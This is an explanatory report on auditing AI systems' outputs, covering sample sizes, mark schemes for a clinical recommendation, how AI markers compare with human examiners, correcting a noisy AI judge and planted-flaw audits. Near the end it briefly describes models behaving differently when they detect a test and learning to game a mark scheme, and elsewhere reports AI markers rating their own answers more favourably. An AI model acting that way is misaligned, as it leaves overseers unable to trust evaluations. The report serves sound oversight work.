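A clean sample of 59 outputs is almost no evidence against an error that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, since more than 99% of samples that size would not contain it. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the firm would have to check 29,956 outputs and find no errors. For errors this rare and serious, the firm needs to check every output, for example with a program that recomputes each deadline, and to give clients and staff a way to report mistakes.

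Errors can also cluster. A 5% flaw rate might mean that every memo from one small office is wrong. Drawing individual memos at random still gives a valid limit on the firm's overall flaw rate. Drawing whole client files to save time does not, because memos in the same file tend to share mistakes. If the reviewer takes *m* memos from each file and the correlation between their flaws is ρ, a sample of *n* memos gives about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent memos. If ρ is 0.5, 60 memos drawn equally from six files give about as much information as 11 independent ones.

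When flaws share a feature, the FRC suggests that auditors check every item with that feature. If the one flawed memo in a sample treated a deed as an ordinary contract, the reviewer should check all the memos on deeds rather than dismiss the flaw as a one-off. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022) keeps the rule that auditors may treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, after further work to show that it does not represent the rest.

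The result also applies only to the period the reviewer sampled. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), a paper on an AI tool for radiology, attributes most declines in the performance of such tools to subtle changes in their inputs, such as a new scanning protocol or device. The model may not have changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) calls for alarms that detect such changes and prompt a human review.

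*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes separate tests for changes in the inputs and for a fall in performance. The input test can run all the time because it doesn't need the right answers, which are often late, expensive or unavailable. For example, the law firm could track the share of memos about deeds and draw a new sample if that share jumped from 2% to 10%.

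## Marking the sampled steps and acting on the result

After a hospital samples its AI system's treatment recommendations, someone has to decide which of the sampled recommendations are good enough. In the earlier example of the 67-year-old man with iron-deficiency anaemia, an invented hospital guideline is that a man with unexplained iron deficiency should take iron tablets and have a camera examination of his stomach and bowel, whatever medicines he takes, because he may have cancer.

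### A mark scheme for one recommendation

Suppose the system could produce either of two recommendations for this man. Both report his haemoglobin and ferritin correctly and note that he takes naproxen, a painkiller that can make the stomach bleed. The sound recommendation treats the cause as unknown and advises a daily iron tablet and the camera examinations. It also notes that the system found no report of an earlier bowel examination, and that a recent normal result could change the plan.

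The flawed one concludes that the naproxen caused the bleeding. It recommends stopping the naproxen, taking a daily iron tablet and repeating the blood test in three months. It adds that the record doesn't show how long he has taken naproxen, and that a short course would be a less likely cause.

| Part | What earns one mark | Sound output | Flawed output |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Facts | Haemoglobin and ferritin match the record | 1 | 1 |
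| Facts | Gives the dates of both tests | 0 | 1 |
| Facts | Lists medicines that can cause bleeding | 1 | 1 |
| Guideline | Cites the version in force | 1 | 1 |
| Guideline | Uses the part that covers men of his age | 1 | 1 |
| Application | Compares both results with the guideline's limits | 1 | 1 |
| Application | Treats the cause as unexplained despite the naproxen | 1 | 0 |
| Conclusion | Recommends iron at the guideline's dose | 1 | 1 |
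| Conclusion | Refers him for the camera examinations | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | States what is missing and how it could change the plan | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 9 | 8 |

Each criterion is a yes-or-no question because markers agree better on those than on finer scales, according to *SoK*, Nagl's (2026) review of how people and AI systems mark legal answers. Marking each criterion separately also shows where an output went wrong. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) likewise scored AI-written second opinions separately on facts, use of data, reasoning, conclusion, management and safety.

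The totals are a poor guide to which recommendation is safe. With a pass mark of 7, both would pass, although the second could delay a cancer diagnosis by months. Follow-through marks could close the gap between their scores. Nagl explains that German law bars examiners from penalising the same error twice, so the flawed output might keep the mark for a conclusion that followed from blaming the naproxen and score 9, the same as the sound one.

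### Faults that fail an output

The hospital therefore needs a list of faults that fail an output whatever its total:

- an invented fact, or one from another patient's record, that the recommendation depends on
- a treatment or dose that the record rules out, for example because of an allergy
- the omission of an action that the guideline treats as essential or urgent
- an outdated or inapplicable guideline, if the right one would lead to different treatment
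- a firm recommendation when a missing fact could reverse it.

The flawed output fails on the third. All five errors are in steps that the conclusion depends on, so each counts as a flaw under the sampling plan. The total is useful mainly for identifying what needs fixing.

Markers should have the list of fatal errors before they start. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an AI marker received an exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points. Without a list of fatal errors, the AI marker had no instruction to let a single error outweigh the rest. Nobody has tested whether such a list would have corrected its marking.

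A good recommendation may also depart from the scheme. If this man could not tolerate iron tablets, a doctor might reasonably choose an infusion, but a marker who followed the table literally would deduct a mark. Nagl advises sending such unforeseen answers to the examiner. If the scheme is wrong, the hospital should correct it, record the new version and re-mark every affected output.

### How closely AI markers match examiners

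Doctors' time is expensive, so the hospital may want an AI system to do the marking. In recent physics exams, AI markers' totals have been close to the examiners', but their marks for individual steps have differed more often.

Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mark 520 handwritten submissions using the official mark schemes. Its totals correlated with the official ones at 0.91 to 0.97, and its marks would have selected the same five students for India's Physics Olympiad team. On 7,058 question parts, it gave exactly the official mark 63% of the time, and 70% in a second round with revised instructions. Where the examiners had given partial credit, it matched their mark only 33% of the time, even in the second round.

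The AI tended to mark too generously. It sometimes gave credit for plausible symbols or diagrams, or gave too much for a final answer that looked right despite serious errors in the reasoning, which an audit of reasoning is supposed to catch. More explicit criteria raised exact agreement on one quantum-computing question from 15% to 45%. But the researchers wrote those criteria after studying disagreements on the same scripts, so the gain on a new exam may be smaller.

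Asking the AI how confident it is would help the hospital decide what to check first, but high confidence would not be enough reason to skip a check. In the Olympiad selection exams, GPT-5.5 marked 1,724 question parts with high confidence and no request for review. In 87 of them (5%), its mark differed from the official one by more than a point.

AI markers have improved quickly. *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) compares three successive systems on the same ETH Zurich thermodynamics exam, using 252 students' scripts. A straight-line fit to the human totals accounted for 46% of the variation in the AI's totals in the 2024 study (R² = 0.46) and 94% with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. On a question that required a diagram, R² rose from almost zero to 0.80. The gain doesn't come from better models alone, because the newer system also had a revised mark scheme and read the handwriting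 directly, and the exam may have been in the model's training data.

Matching totals can also hide errors that cancel out. In Kortemeyer's example, a question has four steps worth one mark each. The human marker credits the first two and the AI credits the last two, so both award two marks while disagreeing about every step. The hospital should therefore compare its AI marker's marks with doctors' marks on each criterion.

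Using several AI markers helps only if they mark independently. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, had three models mark transcripts of oral exams at New York University. At first, all three gave the same score on 29% of judgements in one group of students and 49% in the next. When each model was given the others' marks and reasons, agreement rose to 74% and 86%. This may have corrected real mistakes or just moved the models toward one another's scores. One model stayed more lenient than the other two throughout, and the comparison with human marks was informal and not blind.

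The New York exams also show why a language model shouldn't draw the audit sample. The researchers told the model conducting the exam to choose one of eight case studies at random, and it chose the same one in six of the first seven exams.

### Marking legal and medical reasoning

In law, the accuracy of AI marking depends heavily on the subject and the model. In *GradeLegal* (2026), GPT-5 marked German law exams using a sample solution and a mark scheme. In public law, its agreement with the human marks reached a weighted kappa of 0.91, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That matched the agreement between human markers. Nagl reports only 0.60 in criminal law. The two subjects together had just 87 scripts, and giving the same materials to the next version, GPT-5.1, made its marks less accurate. Nagl found no study that tested whether an AI marker gives proper credit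 for a defensible alternative answer.

Medical reasoning is harder to mark than medical documentation. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement between AI markers and physicians of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as documentation, and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex ones such as diagnosis and safety. Physicians agreed with one another only slightly better on the complex tasks, at 0.57 to 0.73, so an AI marker had little room to match them more closely.

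In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) compared nine AI markers with ten physicians on short answers to 3,800 questions. The best AI marker's kappa was 0.694, against 0.709 for the physicians. But four of the five models that marked their own answers rated them more favourably than unrelated models did. Most of the AI markers almost never declined to judge an answer, whereas physicians declined more often as questions got harder.

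Choosing a marker from a different company than the system's developer reduces the risk of favouritism, but markers still differ in how strict they are. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), three leading models using the same mark scheme disagreed with physicians and with one another about the same answers. On one set of cases, GPT-5 scored the answers 15 percentage points below the physicians' average, while Gemini matched it. AI markers can be too harsh in finance as well. In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), a human marker gave essays for a professional investment exam 5.6 points more on average than the AI did.

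The mark for stated uncertainty needs particular care because AI markers may be too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four AI markers with clinicians on 50 responses to questions that often lacked necessary information. GPT-5.5 accepted 16 responses that the stricter clinician rejected, and rejected only one that this clinician accepted. The other three also erred mostly towards leniency. The hospital could let an AI marker check the haemoglobin result and leave the uncertainty mark to a doctor.

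The hospital can't predict from a published agreement figure how well its own marker will perform. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement was specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. The hospital therefore needs doctors to mark some of the same outputs as its marker.

### Correcting an imperfect marker

Suppose an AI marker checks 1,500 recommendations and flags 180 (12%) as flawed. Doctors have also marked a subset, and comparing their marks with the AI's shows that it catches 80% of flawed recommendations (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of sound ones (its specificity). Because the AI flags some sound recommendations and misses some flawed ones, 12% is not the true rate of flawed recommendations.

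If θ is the true share of flawed outputs, the share that the AI flags, p, has two parts:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025):

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 ≈ 9.3%

| | Flagged by the AI | Cleared by the AI | Total |
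|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flawed | 112 | 28 | 140 |
| Sound | 68 | 1,292 | 1,360 |
| Total | 180 | 1,320 | 1,500 |

More than a third of the flagged outputs are sound. The AI marker wrongly flags one sound output in 20, so without the correction, even a perfect system would appear to have a flaw rate of 5%.

The doctors should mark a random subset without seeing the AI's verdicts. If they checked only flagged outputs, they would never find the flaws that the AI misses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains how to estimate the AI's sensitivity and specificity from such a subset. The outputs that the doctors judged flawed are used to estimate sensitivity, and those they judged sound are used to estimate specificity.

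Flaws are fairly rare, so the human-marked subset has to be large. At a true flaw rate of 9.3%, 500 marked outputs would contain about 47 flawed ones, and if the measured sensitivity were 80%, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Uncertainty about specificity affects the estimated flaw rate even more. With about 453 sound outputs, a measured specificity of 95% could really be 93% or 97%, which would put the flaw rate at about 7% or 12%, both above a tolerable error rate of 5%.

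If the human-labelled subset is small, the correction can produce impossible error rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to AI systems that recommend films and other products. For one catalogue, the estimate of specificity used only three human labels, and three of the four corrected error rates came out below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the marker is poor, because sensitivity and specificity then add up to little more than 1 and the formula divides by a number close to zero.

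### An AI auditor and planted flaws

Researchers can also measure what an auditor catches by planting flaws, much as exam boards slip already-marked answers into a marker's work. Liu and Yang (2026) did this in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight statistical models on data from a large trial to predict how stroke patients will fare, and made three flawed copies of each.

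Each copy had one planted flaw. The flaw underestimated the risk for a group of patients, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The underestimates were large enough to turn a 50% risk into 27%. GPT-6 Astra then audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had planted flaws. It could not see inside them but could enter made-up patients and study the predictions.

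GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%, and listed it first in all but one of those. The three runs on each model either all found the flaw or all missed it, so the evidence amounts to 24 tests, with a confidence interval of 80% to 99%. A script the researchers wrote to look for the three kinds of flaw used in the study found all 24. The prompt named those three kinds, so the study doesn't show how well the AI would find a kind the prompt didn't mention.

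False alarms were the larger problem. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of those described real features of the model that were too small to pass, but 164 reports (15% of those checked) described something they could not find.

The auditor also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. Some of those reports may have been right, since a model trained on real patients can have other faults. But if a hospital treated any report as a flag, the auditor's specificity would be only about 12%. With a sensitivity of 96%, the correction formula would divide by about 0.08, making the corrected estimate useless.

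Liu and Yang suggest having the AI propose possible problems and a program check each one on the model before a person reads the list. A hospital that already knows which faults it is worried about could start with a script. Neither method has been tested on written recommendations, where a program can check a ferritin value but not whether a doctor should blame the naproxen.

### Accepting, restricting or withdrawing the system

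The hospital should decide before marking which results would lead to which action, or it may be tempted to explain away a bad one.

| Decision | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The sample meets the limit set in advance, and no flaw in it points to serious harm | Doctors find no flaws in 59 recommendations, at a tolerable rate of 5% |
| Restrict | The flaws affect a group that staff can identify beforehand | The flaws all concern patients with kidney disease, so doctors handle those patients without the system |
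| Add human review | A reviewer can see the flaw and has time to act | A doctor checks the cause and the referrals before the patient hears the plan |
| Retrain or repair | The flaws have a cause that someone can fix | The system keeps retrieving a withdrawn guideline |
| Withdraw | Serious flaws have no known cause, or nobody could catch them in time | The system mixes up patients' results and the developer can't explain why |

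A sample can stay within its limit for flaws and still contain one that needs action. Under a plan that allows one flaw in 93 outputs, a system would pass even if that flaw was a missed cancer referral. The hospital should still find out why the referral was missed and whether it could happen again.

Human review can make a system usable when it would fail on its own. In the example with 1,500 recommendations, the flaw rate of 9.3% is too high. If the AI marker checks every recommendation, it flags 180, of which 112 are flawed. If doctors correct all 112, only the 28 flawed recommendations the marker missed reach patients, or 1.9%. If doctors catch only three-quarters of the 112, 56 flawed recommendations reach patients, or 3.7%. Both rates are below 5%, but the second may be more realistic, given how often clinicians followed bad advice in experiments. The hospital would have to sample the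 recommendations after review to find the actual rate.

Retraining is often unnecessary. If the system retrieves a withdrawn guideline, the hospital can remove the document from its database. With or without retraining, the repaired system needs testing on a new sample, because repeating the cases that exposed the flaw shows only that the system now handles those cases.

These decisions don't help patients who have already received a flawed recommendation. Someone has to call the man who was told to wait three months and look for other patients whose bleeding the system attributed to a painkiller.

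### Where a model differs from an exam candidate

A hospital can give a model the same case 50 times, or change one fact and run the case again. In this respect a model is easier to examine than a student, who gets tired and remembers the question.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used this to test 18 models on tasks that are easy for people, such as counting mugs in a picture. They wrote 136 questions, each with three close variants, and asked every version six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average chance of getting all four versions right on four tries each was 85.8%. For Claude Opus 5.5, which was not among the five, the figures were 91.2% and 63.0%.

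Repeating a question and varying it reveal different weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and had a 97.5% chance of answering the same version correctly four times in a row, so repetition revealed very little. Its score fell to 92.4% when it had to get all four versions of a question right. A hospital should therefore vary its test cases as well as repeat them, for instance by changing the patient's name or the order of the blood results. The researchers had chosen questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these failure rates don't apply to ordinary work.

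The comparison with students is weaker for the skills an exam can take for granted. A medical examiner can assume that a candidate who interprets ferritin results can also read them off a page. Kelly and colleagues found that people and models struggled with different things. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The models almost always solved the logic puzzles that people found hardest, but counting objects and reading text in images were among the tasks they did worst. A mark scheme for a model therefore has to include checks that would be a waste of time with a doctor, such as whether the haemoglobin result matches the record.

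A model may also detect that it is being tested, which is a problem because an auditor wants to see its ordinary work. For example, an invented patient with an unusually tidy record could prompt more careful answers than real patients get. Marking live outputs avoids this problem because the model produced them during real work.

Developers can train a model on a mark scheme, and the model may then learn to write a sentence about uncertainty in every recommendation because it earns a mark. Nagl cites experiments in which prompts tuned to score well with one strict AI marker worked less well with others. The hospital can keep some criteria and cases from the developer, as Kelly and colleagues did by publishing only about a fifth of their questions.

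Each version of a model needs its own sample because an update can make the model better or worse at a particular task. On Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%.

Updates can also change how severely an AI marker marks, and Nagl reports shifts of as much as 133 points out of 1,000. If the hospital updates the marker and the recommendation system at once, a fall in the flaw rate could mean better recommendations or a more lenient marker. To find out which, the hospital can have the new marker re-mark stored outputs that doctors have already marked. Doctors also need to mark some of the new system's outputs, because a marker that caught 80% of the old system's flaws may catch a smaller share of the new system's.
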